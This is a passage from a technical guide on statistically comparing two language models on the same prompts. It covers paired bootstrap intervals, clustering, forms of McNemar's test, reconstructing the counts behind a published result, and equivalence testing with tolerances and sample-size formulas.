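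*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) averages over training seeds within each bootstrap round. This gives a better estimate of each method's average, but the interval still leaves out the variation between training runs.

### How much pairing helps

Step 3 keeps the two models' outcomes together. If the team instead resampled each model's outcomes separately, it would treat them as results on unrelated sets of prompts. With two win rates near 50% and n prompts, the half-widths of the 95% intervals are approximately

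separate resampling: 1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n)

paired resampling: 1.96 × √(d/n)

where d is the share of discordant prompts and the difference is close to zero. With 1,170 prompts, separate resampling gives about ±4 points. If 2.5% of the prompts are discordant, pairing gives about ±0.9. Matching that precision without pairing would take about 20 times as many prompts.

Paired resampling gives a narrower interval because of the 1,141 prompts on which both models win or both lose. These prompts add nothing to the difference in win rates, but under separate resampling their number varies independently for each model, which widens the interval.

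Most comparisons benefit less from pairing, because few models agree this closely. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 comparisons between public models on standard benchmarks. A paired test needed fewer questions in every case, by a median factor of 2.15 and a maximum of 5.4. If sampling and judge noise made 20% of the team's prompts discordant, the paired interval would be about ±2.6 points. A 2.5% discordance rate is plausible only with a very consistent judge and models that answer very similarly.

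### Several responses per prompt

If the team samples several responses per prompt to reduce the noise from generation, it should average each model's outcomes on each prompt, then resample prompts as before. Treating four responses to each of 1,170 prompts as 4,680 independent results could make the interval as narrow as half its proper width, because responses to the same prompt share its difficulty.

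Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the variance of a model's average score only up to a limit. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. Compared with one response per prompt, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts.

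The gain from averaging several answers per prompt can be much larger for the difference between two similar models, because the same prompts tend to be hard for both. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. The noise from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the noise from the sampled answers. Averaging 36 answers per task would therefore cut the standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per task.

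Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce the noise from sampling responses. At the normal temperature, PPO might win on a prompt 51% of the time and DPO 49%. At temperature zero, each model may give only its most likely answer, which can turn that small difference into a win for one model. Averaging more responses won't fix this, because nearly all of them will be the same. The team should test at the temperature it will use in production.

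### Prompts that come in groups

Prompts are often related. Several may come from one conversation, be about the same document or be translations of the same question. If the PPO model handles a document better, it may win on every question about that document, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole groups of related prompts, keeping both models' outcomes on each prompt.

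Ignoring groups can make standard errors much too small. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. Grouping the questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The effect was smaller in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas with six comparisons in each group. Resampling whole groups widened its intervals by 11% to 27%.

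The design effect estimates how much grouping increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × correlation within groups

For a comparison of two models, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their outcomes on prompts in the same group. If the 1,170 prompts came from 117 conversations with ten prompts each, and this correlation was 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the interval would widen from ±0.9 to about ±1.2 points.

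Even a tiny correlation between questions in the same group matters when the groups are large. Kotawala took the top ten models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and compared each model with the one ranked just below it. A pair counted as unresolved if the test had too few questions to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the observed size. Treating questions as independent left 4 of the 9 pairs unresolved, and clustering them by subject raised this to 6.

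One of the two pairs that changed was the fourth- and fifth-ranked models, which differed by 6.6 points. Their correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but an average subject has 859 questions, so the design effect was 31.5. This raised the number of questions needed from 433 to 13,621. The lead depended heavily on particular subjects, and for this comparison the 12,032 questions were equivalent to only about 380 independent ones.

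The result depends on how the questions are grouped. Splitting each subject in half left 5 pairs unresolved, grouping by difficulty left all 9, and grouping at random brought the number back to 4. Grouping by difficulty is questionable because Kotawala defined difficulty by the accuracy of the same ten models. The correlations are also uncertain because there are only 14 subjects, but at least 5 pairs remained unresolved in 999 of Kotawala's 1,000 resamples of the subjects.

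Whether to treat subjects as clusters also depends on what the team wants to claim. If the 14 subjects represent a wider range of topics, another test might have included different ones, so the team should resample whole subjects. If the team cares only about these subjects in these proportions, it should keep all 14 and resample the questions within each. A company that knows its traffic is 60% programming and 40% chat can hold that mix fixed in the same way, while still resampling related prompts as a group.

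### When the intervals fail

Both normal and bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often each interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals for one model's accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, as were both types of interval in paired comparisons.

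Kotawala got better results in simulations with 500 questions, where the paired bootstrap found a false difference at close to the intended 5% rate. However, those simulated models disagreed on far more than 2.5% of questions. For very similar models, the number of prompts on which they disagree matters more than the total number of prompts, because the other prompts add nothing to the estimated spread.

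Suppose 1% of all possible prompts are discordant and the team tests 200. About 13% of the time, it will find no discordant prompts. The bootstrap and normal intervals will then both shrink to a single point, as the bootstrap interval does for decision match when there are no mismatches. But finding none in 200 is compatible with a true discordance rate of up to about 1.5%, so the win rates could still differ by that much.

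Having few groups causes similar problems, even when each group contains many responses. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 items with 84 responses each. For harmful compliance, which was rare, a standard test gave a p-value of 0.025, but a bootstrap over items gave 0.18. Some resamples contained so few harmful responses that their standard errors became unstable.

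For a single win rate without ties on a small test, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula that gives sensible results even near 0% and 100%. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian model that estimates both success rates and the correlation between them. Two almost identical models would have a near-perfect correlation, but the Bayesian model's default starting assumptions make such a correlation very unlikely. A team testing whether two models are the same should therefore check how much the interval changes under other assumptions.

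## McNemar's test on paired prompts

The paired bootstrap interval depends almost entirely on the discordant prompts, where one model wins and the other loses. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only those prompts. It gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the two models are equally likely to win a discordant prompt.

The test starts from a table that sorts the prompts by both models' results against the baseline. For the example of 1,170 prompts from the previous section, the table is:

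| | DPO wins | DPO loses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO wins | 570 | b = 16 |
| PPO loses | c = 13 | 571 |

PPO alone won b of the discordant prompts, and DPO alone won the other c. The remaining 1,141 prompts count equally towards both win rates, so the rates differ by (b − c)/n, where n is the total number of prompts. If the true win rates are equal, each discordant prompt is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as the data did.

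### Four forms of the test

Researchers calculate that chance in four ways:

- The uncorrected form computes χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) and looks up the result in the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A value above 3.84 gives p < 0.05.
- The continuity-corrected form uses χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c). The subtraction allows for the fact that counts move in whole steps while the chi-squared distribution is smooth.
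- The exact form doubles the probability of getting at most min(b, c) heads in b + c fair tosses. If b = c, the p-value is 1.
- The mid-p form takes the exact p-value and subtracts the probability of getting exactly min(b, c) heads. If b = c, it subtracts half of that probability.

Recent papers on language models use different forms of the test. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the uncorrected form, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the corrected form, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, uses the exact form. The choice can determine whether a result is significant. Kotawala reports that, of the 10,042 questions in HellaSwag, Gemma 7B alone answered 295 correctly and Llama 3 8B alone answered 249 correctly, a difference of 0.46 percentage points in accuracy.

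| Form | p for 295 against 249 | p for 16 against 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.049 | 0.58 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| Exact | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| Mid-p | 0.049 | 0.58 |

A researcher who chose the form of McNemar's test after seeing the HellaSwag data could report either verdict from the same weak evidence.

The exact form gives larger p-values because prompt counts are whole numbers, so the possible p-values rarely fall exactly at 5%. With 29 discordant prompts, a 20–9 split gives an exact p-value of 0.061 and a 21–8 split gives 0.024. Two equally good models would therefore get a significant result 2.4% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The mid-p value for the 20–9 split is 0.043.

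Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs of observations. The rate averaged about 2% for the exact and corrected forms, 3.5% for mid-p and 4.3% for the uncorrected form. Mid-p's rate never exceeded 5%. The uncorrected form's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-p, or the uncorrected form if rates slightly above 5% are acceptable, and advise against the other two in all situations.

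The choice of form matters less when there are more questions. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, every form had a false positive rate within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%. When the true difference was large enough that theory predicted an 80% chance of detecting it, the uncorrected and mid-p forms typically detected it 79% of the time, and the exact and corrected forms 76%. In the worst case, the exact and corrected forms fell about 10 points short of 80%, and the other two fell 5 or 6 points short.

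The exact and corrected forms are more cautious, and their larger p-values make the models look more alike. This favors the result that a team hoping to find no difference wants, so mid-p is the better default, and the team should name it in the plan.

### Reconstructing the counts behind a published p-value

Gaikwad reports a win-rate difference of +0.3 points, an interval from −0.6 to +1.2 and a McNemar p-value of 0.71, but no counts and no form of the test. The 16 and 13 in the table above are a reconstruction, which assumes that the interval and the test used the same outcomes, with no ties and one response per prompt. The arithmetic is:

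- difference: (16 − 13)/1,170 = 0.26 points, which rounds to 0.3
- standard error: √29/1,170 = 0.46 points
- interval: 0.256 ± 1.96 × 0.460, or −0.646 to +1.158, which rounds to −0.6 and +1.2
- exact p-value: 2 × 0.3555 = 0.71

The p-value and interval together narrow down the number of prompts, which the interval alone could not determine. Under these assumptions, 16–13 is the only split that fits both. A 15–12 split gives an exact p-value of 0.70 and 17–14 gives 0.72, while a gap of two or four prompts gives either the wrong p-value or too wide an interval. The total is less certain because bootstrap limits vary a little from run to run, so anything from about 1,100 to 1,200 prompts would fit.

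The uncorrected form of McNemar's test could not have produced a p-value of 0.71 from these outcomes, because the published difference and interval limit its p-value to at most about 0.59. So either Gaikwad used the exact or corrected form, or the test and the interval came from different data.

If the reconstruction is right, only 2.5% of the prompts were discordant (95% Wilson interval 1.7% to 3.5%). That is very low for two models trained by different methods. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed copy of it on benchmark questions. More than 12% of the questions were discordant in half of the comparisons, and fewer than 6.4% were in a quarter of them. The median was as low as 3.4% on one benchmark, so 2.5% is possible, but it would mean that replacing PPO with DPO changed fewer results than compressing a single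 model usually does.

### Equal wins with frequent disagreement

McNemar's test compares b with c, so it cannot measure how often the models agree. Suppose 1,000 prompts give b = c = 300. The uncorrected and exact p-values are both 1, yet the models got different results on 60% of the prompts. Sampling noise could not explain so much disagreement. If a model wins a prompt with probability q, two independent responses from the model get different results with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 50%.

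Two pairs of models from Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, with its 12,032 questions, show the same thing in real data:

| Models | b | c | Difference | Discordant share | Uncorrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b | 32 | 20 | 0.10 points | 0.4% | 0.096 |
| Arcee-Blitz and Homer-Qwen2.5-72B | 1,449 | 1,439 | 0.08 points | 24.0% | 0.85 |

The first two models are nearly interchangeable on this test, and the other two differ on almost a quarter of the questions. Using the p-value as a measure of similarity would wrongly rank the second pair as more similar than the first.

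Singh found a similar case when comparing GPTQ and AWQ, two ways of compressing a model by storing its weights in fewer bits. On 1,000 GSM8K problems, averaged over five runs, the GPTQ version alone was right on 9.12% and the AWQ version alone on 8.54%. Rounded to whole problems, these are 91 and 85, which give an exact p-value of about 0.71. Gaikwad's p-value is the same, but the discordant share here is 17.6%, seven times the share reconstructed for Gaikwad.

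Two models with exactly the same accuracy can still get different questions right. This happened in 128 of the 145 comparisons in Singh's collection where the compressed model's accuracy exactly matched the original's. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called such changes in correctness "flips" and proposed reporting their share alongside accuracy. They also found that compressed models with accuracy similar to the original's could be clearly worse at writing free-form answers.

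A team should therefore always report b, c and n with McNemar's p-value, so that readers can calculate the discordant share. The ratio b/c, which *Compound Prompt Constraints* reports as an odds ratio, is a useful addition but can't replace the counts, because 3 against 3 and 300 against 300 both give 1. When b is 16 and c is 13, the ratio is 1.23 with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.6, so the data are compatible with either model winning discordant prompts considerably more often than the other.

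The team should also compare the discordant share with the share in the same-method control, because two runs of the same model can be discordant on many prompts. If the model's chance of winning is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, the runs will be discordant on a third of them, and judge noise adds more. A share of 20% might turn out to be normal in the control.

Even a low share of discordant pairs doesn't mean that the models give the same answers. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) counts how often models choose different answers on MMLU-Pro, including different wrong answers. Among models with accuracy above 60%, the rate ranged from 16% to 38%.

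Opposite differences on different kinds of prompts also cancel. The second experiment in Gaikwad's appendix gave one of two DPO models a reference that varied between prompts. The models' overall win rates were 51.0% and 51.4%, but on a set of prompts where the change was expected to matter, they were 48.2% and 59.1%, with a McNemar p-value below 0.01. Gaikwad again gives no counts. A team that expects a difference on certain prompts should plan a separate test on them, and lower the significance threshold if it plans several such tests.

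### Why the bootstrap and McNemar's test are not separate evidence

Gaikwad lists the bootstrap interval under "win rate parity" and McNemar's test under "behavioral parity", as if they measured different things. Both measure b − c. When every outcome is a win or a loss, the paired bootstrap's standard error is very close to

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Dividing the difference in win rates by this standard error gives

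z = (b − c) / √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)

The square root of the uncorrected McNemar statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The variances used for the 95% interval and the uncorrected test differ only in the term (b − c)²/n. With discordant counts of 16 and 13, that term is 9/1,170, or 0.008, while b + c is 29, so z is 0.557 with or without it. The interval will therefore include zero in almost exactly the cases where the uncorrected p-value is above 0.05.

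The p-value and the bootstrap interval can disagree when a result is close to the significance threshold. For the HellaSwag pair, the uncorrected p-value was 0.049, but Kotawala's bootstrap interval included zero. The normal interval's lower limit is about 0.003 points above zero, so rounding or a few unusual resamples can move a bootstrap limit below zero.

Gaikwad's acceptance rule omits McNemar's test, but this matters only if the test and the interval used different outcomes. If they used the same outcomes, the interval could not include zero when the p-value was 0.001. Tau and decision match were also nearly the same condition, so the four measures provide roughly two pieces of evidence. The McNemar table is still useful because its counts show how often the models disagreed, which an interval doesn't show directly.

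### How many prompts are needed to detect a difference

The number of prompts needed depends on the size of the difference and on how closely the models' results follow each other. For a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (p_A − p_B)²

σ² = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

p_A and p_B are the two win rates, and ρ is the correlation between the models' results on the same prompt. In Kotawala's example, one model wins 65% of the time, the other wins 60%, and ρ is 0.3. Then σ² is 0.2275 + 0.24 − 0.1402, or 0.3273, and the formula gives 1,028 prompts. About 339 of them would be discordant, split roughly 195 to 144.

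Using common software to plan a paired test can give half the number of prompts needed. Kotawala entered the same win rates into G*Power and R's pwr package, two standard tools for planning sample sizes, which returned 736 prompts for each of two independent groups. Multiplying 736 by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing gives 515, which is too low because 736 is the figure for one group, while a paired difference contains the variance of both models' results. With 515 prompts, the chance of detecting the 5-point difference would be only about 51%.

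The correct formula worked well on real benchmark results. Kotawala took three pairs of models that differed by 6 to 10 points, repeatedly drew the number of questions the formula recommended at random, and ran McNemar's test on each draw. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the draws. With 20% fewer questions, the rate fell to about 70%.

Few teams know ρ in advance, but they can estimate the discordant share from a small pilot. Since σ² equals the discordant share minus the squared difference, the formula becomes

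n = 7.85 × (discordant share − difference²) / difference²

| Discordant share | Prompts to detect 2 points | Prompts to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 970 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 7,800 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 15,700 |
| 60% | 11,800 | 47,100 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts. If the reconstruction is right, Gaikwad's test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 percentage points. If 20% of the prompts had been discordant, a test on the same 1,170 prompts would have had that chance only for differences of about 3.7 percentage points or more.

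A significant result can also come from a test that is too small. Reliably detecting a true difference as large as the one observed on HellaSwag would take 20,255 questions, about twice as many as the benchmark has, and a repeat with 10,042 new questions would reach significance only about half the time. A non-significant result does not prove that the models are the same, and the number of questions needed to show that they are requires a separate calculation.

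The formula also assumes independent prompts. If prompts come in groups, the team should multiply n by the design effect and, when testing, divide the uncorrected χ² by it. Such groups can be easy to miss, depending on the unit of analysis. *MameLoshnLM* treats each token as a separate observation when it compares models at finding the dictionary forms of Yiddish words. Tokens in the same sentence share a context, so its p-values may be too small.

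### Scoring ties

The two-by-two table has no place for a tie with the baseline. Some researchers drop ties, as *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) does in its McNemar tests. When each model faces a common baseline, dropping every prompt that contains a tie can discard most of the evidence. Suppose 130 of 1,000 prompts have different outcomes for the two models:

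| PPO's outcome | DPO's outcome | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Tie | 60 |
| Tie | Win | 30 |
| Win | Loss | 20 |
| Loss | Win | 20 |

If prompts with ties are dropped, each model does better on 20 of the remaining prompts, and the p-value is 1. If they are kept, one model does better on 80 prompts and the other on 50, and the p-value without a continuity correction is 0.009. The second count treats a prompt where one model wins and the other ties the same as one where one model wins and the other loses.

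If the team scores a tie as half a win, it should use the same scores in the test. With d as PPO's score minus DPO's on each prompt,

z = (sum of d) / √(sum of d²)

In the example, the sum of d is 15 and the sum of d² is 62.5, which gives z = 1.90 and p = 0.06. Without ties, the formula reduces to the uncorrected McNemar test. The formula also tests the same difference as a bootstrap that counts ties as half, so the two results won't conflict because of how ties are scored.

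In a head-to-head comparison, b and c are the numbers of prompts each model won. Ten wins and five losses give an exact p-value of 0.30, whether there were no ties or 85. Every prompt without a tie is discordant, so if the judge must always pick a winner, the discordant share is 100% even for two identical models. The share is therefore informative only if the judge can declare ties.

### Several responses per prompt

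As with the bootstrap, entering several responses to one prompt as separate rows overstates the evidence. If each model gave four identical responses to every prompt, the counts of 16 and 13 would become 64 and 52, and the uncorrected p-value would fall from 0.58 to 0.27 without any new information. The team should instead set d in the formula above to the difference between the two models' average outcomes on each prompt.

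In Wang's comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the difference was 1.7 standard errors (p = 0.09) with one answer per task, and 3.5 standard errors (p = 0.0005) after averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints.

When each prompt's result is an average, the models can differ by a quarter or half of a win, so there is no single discordant share. The team can instead report the share of prompts on which the averages differ by at least half a win, and the same share for two sets of responses from one model.

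## From "no difference found" to evidence of equivalence

Gaikwad accepted the two models' win rates as equal because the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Under this rule, a smaller test is easier to pass. Suppose PPO's true win rate is 5 points higher than DPO's, and 20% of prompts are discordant. The chance that McNemar's test finds no significant difference, so that the models pass, depends on the number of prompts:

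| Prompts | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50 | 88% |
| 100 | 80% |
| 400 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 6% |

If "no difference found" counts as a pass, a team that wants its models to pass can test them on fewer prompts, because a smaller test is less likely to detect a difference. Stata's *power pairedproportions* command does the power calculation for a given difference and discordant share.

The rule also goes wrong on very large tests. With 100,000 prompts, of which 2.5% are discordant, a true difference of 0.3 points is about six standard errors from zero. The models would almost certainly fail, although few users would notice the difference.

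### Two one-sided tests

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that the models differ by at least the tolerance. The team may call them equivalent only if the data refute this hypothesis. The standard procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), which Donald Schuirmann described in 1987 for showing that two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream to the same extent.

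With an observed difference d, a standard error SE and a tolerance t, the two test statistics are

z₁ = (d + t) / SE and z₂ = (d − t) / SE

If z₁ is above 1.645, the team rejects the hypothesis that the true difference is −t or lower. If z₂ is below −1.645, they reject the hypothesis that it is +t or higher. The team needs both results, so the p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

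The team can run the same test more easily by computing the 90% interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, and concluding equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −t and +t. A 90% interval is strict enough because it leaves 5% on each side, and a true difference cannot be both too high and too low. If the true difference is exactly +t, a false verdict of equivalence requires an error in the upper test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

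Small tests no longer have an advantage. With 100 prompts and 20% of them discordant, the 90% interval extends more than 7 points on either side of the estimate, so it cannot fit inside a 2-point tolerance.

### Applying TOST to paired wins

For two models tested on the same prompts, d is (b − c)/n, and SE is the paired standard error from the previous section, √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. The counts reconstructed for Gaikwad's test, 16 against 13, give a 90% interval from about −0.5 to just over +1.0 points. With a tolerance of 1 point, the models narrowly fail the equivalence test (p = 0.053), and with 1.5 points they pass easily (p = 0.003). Narrowing the published 95% interval by the ratio 1.645/1.96 gives nearly the same limits, so the result doesn't depend on the reconstruction. Whether the win rates count as equivalent therefore depends on the tolerance, which Gaikwad never set.

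The standard error above comes from the observed counts. Liu, Hsueh and colleagues' *Tests for equivalence or non-inferiority for paired binary data* (2002) examines an alternative that estimates the standard error by assuming the true difference equals the tolerance. Tango's *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions* (1998) gives a confidence interval that uses this kind of standard error. For Gaikwad's test, the alternative raises the p-value at a tolerance of 1 point from 0.053 to 0.062.

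This alternative is much safer when discordant prompts are rare. If none of 200 prompts is discordant, the ordinary standard error is zero and the models pass at any tolerance. The alternative gives p = 0.08 at a tolerance of 1 point, so the models fail. Hsueh, Liu and Chen (2001) warn in *Unconditional exact tests for equivalence or non-inferiority for paired binary endpoints* that large-sample tests may be unreliable in small samples, and propose an exact test instead.

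Free software can run the ordinary version of the test. The R package *Two One-Sided Tests for Equivalence* (Dinno, 2026) includes the function `tost.mcci`, which takes the four counts of the McNemar table. Users need to set the tolerance explicitly, because the default of 1 means 100 percentage points. *tostmcc* (Dinno, 2017) runs the same test in Stata with a default of 10 points, which is still too wide for most comparisons of models. statpsych's *Sample size for a paired-samples proportion equivalence test* computes the number of prompts needed. Its documentation recommends setting alpha to 0.10, which corresponds to the same 90% interval as an alpha of 0.05 in Dinno's functions.

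### Choosing the tolerance

A team can base its tolerance on the consequences of using a worse model, on the variation between its own training runs, or on the gains that papers usually report.

The first basis relates most directly to the decision. Suppose DPO would save a company $20,000 a month. The company answers a million prompts a month and estimates that each lost win costs it $1 in repeated questions and support. A drop of 2 points would cancel the saving, so the tolerance has to be below 2 points. The $1 figure is the weak part of this calculation, because few companies could estimate it well.

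*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) accepts that users need a smaller tolerance when errors do more harm, but sets its own tolerance at 2 points based on the precision of the measurement. With 2,000 items and accuracy near 95%, the 95% interval for one method's accuracy extends about a point either way, and the paper concludes that 2 points is the smallest tolerance a paired comparison can support. But if 2% of the items were discordant, the 90% interval for the difference would extend only about half a point either way, so a paired comparison could support a smaller tolerance. Basing the tolerance on precision also brings back the original problem, because a smaller test gets a wider tolerance.

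A team that retrains every month already accepts the differences between its own runs, which is a reason to use the same-method control to set the tolerance. But if training is unstable, the tolerance will be wide, so a noisy method becomes easy to replace with a worse one. Noise between runs can also raise or lower performance, while a loss caused by the new method would recur every month.

The result of an equivalence test can depend on the exact tolerance. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares five versions of a language model that differ in how they route each token to parts of the network. Two seeds of one version differed significantly in loss, by 0.013. With a tolerance of 0.02, 5 of the 10 pairs of versions were equivalent, and with 0.03, all 10 were. The paper also includes a sixth version with a different kind of router, to check that the test can detect a real difference.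 Its loss was 0.033 lower than that of the best of the five (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041), so it fails the equivalence test at 0.03, as intended, but it would have passed at 0.05, the widest tolerance in the paper.

Published gains are a third basis for setting the tolerance. If researchers present 2 points as an improvement, it is hard to argue that a 2-point loss is negligible. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) applies similar reasoning to compressed models, setting a tolerance of 3 points because the smallest gain between a 3-billion and a 7-billion-parameter model was 5.2 points. But published gains often come from single runs with favourable settings, so they tend to be too large, which makes a tolerance based on them too large as well.

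Some papers instead set the equivalence margin as a fraction of the standard deviation. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. This is convenient, but the spread of the scores doesn't show how much a 3-point loss would matter to a reader of the translations.

The best basis for the tolerance is how much a difference between the models would matter in use, if a team can estimate that even roughly. Published gains can then serve as an upper limit. The control, which compares runs of the present method with each other, is more useful for planning the number of runs. If those runs differ by more than the tolerance, the team needs more runs rather than a wider tolerance.

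Researchers have to set the tolerance before they see the results, whatever its basis. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal activations, added a tolerance of 7 points at a reviewer's suggestion after the outcomes were known. The paper discloses this and calls the analysis exploratory. Reporting the smallest tolerance at which the models would pass also helps, because readers can compare it with their own. For Gaikwad's test, that tolerance is 1.01 points.

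### How many prompts and runs an equivalence test needs

If the true difference is zero, the number of prompts for an 80% chance of passing is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × discordant share / t²

The second number is 1.282, not the 0.84 used for detecting a difference, because two tied models can fail on either side. Each side gets half of the 20% chance of failure. If the true difference is not zero, one side dominates, and a good approximation is

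n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × discordant share / (t − |true difference|)²

| Discordant share | Tolerance 2 points, true difference 0 | Tolerance 1 point, true difference 0 | Tolerance 1 point, true difference 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 540 | 2,140 | 6,200 |
| 10% | 2,140 | 8,560 | 24,700 |
| 20% | 4,280 | 17,100 | 49,500 |
| 30% | 6,420 | 25,700 | 74,200 |

With about 1,170 prompts and different results on 2.5% of them, Gaikwad's models had only a 40% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 1 percentage point, even if their true rates were identical.

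Singh publishes similar tables for compressed models, but uses 0.84 as the constant where the true difference is zero. The resulting sample sizes give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%, and should be 39% larger. For the two compressed models that disagreed on 17.7% of maths problems, Singh calculates that a tolerance of 2 points requires 2,730 problems, but the correct figure is about 3,780. Singh also states that detecting a difference takes more items than ruling out one of the same size, but with the correct constant, ruling it out takes slightly more.

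Singh is still right on the broader point that the number of questions needed depends on how often the models disagree, not on how hard the questions are. At a tolerance of 2 points and typical disagreement, the corrected figures are about 3,000 questions for MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 1,040 for GPQA, which is much harder.

These numbers apply to two particular models, and a claim about the methods also needs enough training runs. Suppose each method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, the value estimated earlier for DPO on GSM8K. With three runs of each method, the 90% interval would be about ±1.3 points even with unlimited prompts and a perfect tie, so the methods could not pass with a 1-point margin. For an 80% chance of passing, the team would need about 11 runs of each.

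### When only a loss matters

A team that wants to switch from PPO to DPO because DPO is cheaper may only need to show that DPO is not worse by more than the tolerance. It can do this with a non-inferiority test, which is one half of TOST. If the difference is calculated as PPO minus DPO, DPO is non-inferior when the upper limit of the 90% interval is below the tolerance. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this test when a new model is simpler, cheaper or easier to interpret than the current one, and extends it to data that come in groups.

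In Gaikwad's test, the interval runs from −0.5 to just over +1.0. At a tolerance of 1 point, PPO is therefore non-inferior to DPO, but DPO narrowly fails to be non-inferior to PPO. The second result is the one that matters to a team replacing PPO with DPO.

For a tolerance of 1 point and an 80% chance of passing, the one-sided test needs fewer prompts, about 1,550 at 2.5% discordance and 18,500 at 30%. Singh's constant gives these sizes, so Singh's tables are right for non-inferiority.

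*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* applies such a test to a popular 4-bit compression format. With a tolerance of 3 points, the format was clearly non-inferior for the 3-billion-parameter model (p < 0.001). The result narrowly missed significance for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models (p = 0.051 for both, after correction for multiple tests).

A non-inferiority test can justify switching from one method to the other, but it can't support a claim that the two produce functionally identical models, because a DPO model whose win rate was 20 percentage points higher than the PPO model's would also pass.

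### Bayesian versions

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the models are equivalent, which TOST does not, if the team states what it believed about the difference before seeing the data. *Bayesian Equivalence Testing and Meta-Analysis in Two-Arm Trials with Binary Data* (Kpekpena and Muthukumarana, 2018) develops the method for clinical trials in which each patient gets one of two treatments. For models tested on the same prompts, the team would instead estimate the probabilities of the four cells in the McNemar table, then calculate the probability that the difference is within the tolerance.

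With a prior that treats all combinations of the four probabilities as equally likely, the counts from Gaikwad's test give a 94% probability that the true difference is within 1 point, and more than 99% that it is within 1.5 points. If the team had required a 95% probability, the conclusion would have been the same as with TOST.

The resulting probability is easier to explain to a manager than a pair of p-values. A team can also build the results of earlier comparisons into the prior, but a prior that favours equivalence can account for most of the final probability. The team should therefore fix the prior and the required probability in advance, and repeat the calculation with a more sceptical prior. The choice of prior matters most when there are few discordant prompts.

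### Requiring several measures to pass

Gaikwad required tau, decision match and the win-rate difference all to pass. Because all three must pass, each test can keep its 5% error rate. If the win rates truly differ by more than the tolerance, a false verdict of equivalence requires an error in the win-rate test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other two to pass as well can only make a false verdict rarer. TOST uses the same principle, as *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) notes when it compares two kinds of probe for reading a model's internal states.

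This applies only if each measure has a tolerance and an interval. Gaikwad gave no intervals for tau and decision match.

Requiring every test to pass lowers power. Four independent tests that each have an 80% chance of passing have only a 41% chance of all passing, and raising that to 80% would take about 50% more data for each test. Power falls less when the measures are related, because they tend to pass or fail together. Gaikwad's four measures provide only about two separate pieces of evidence, so a team loses little by choosing one measure of decisions and one of wins as its main tests and reporting the others without a pass mark.

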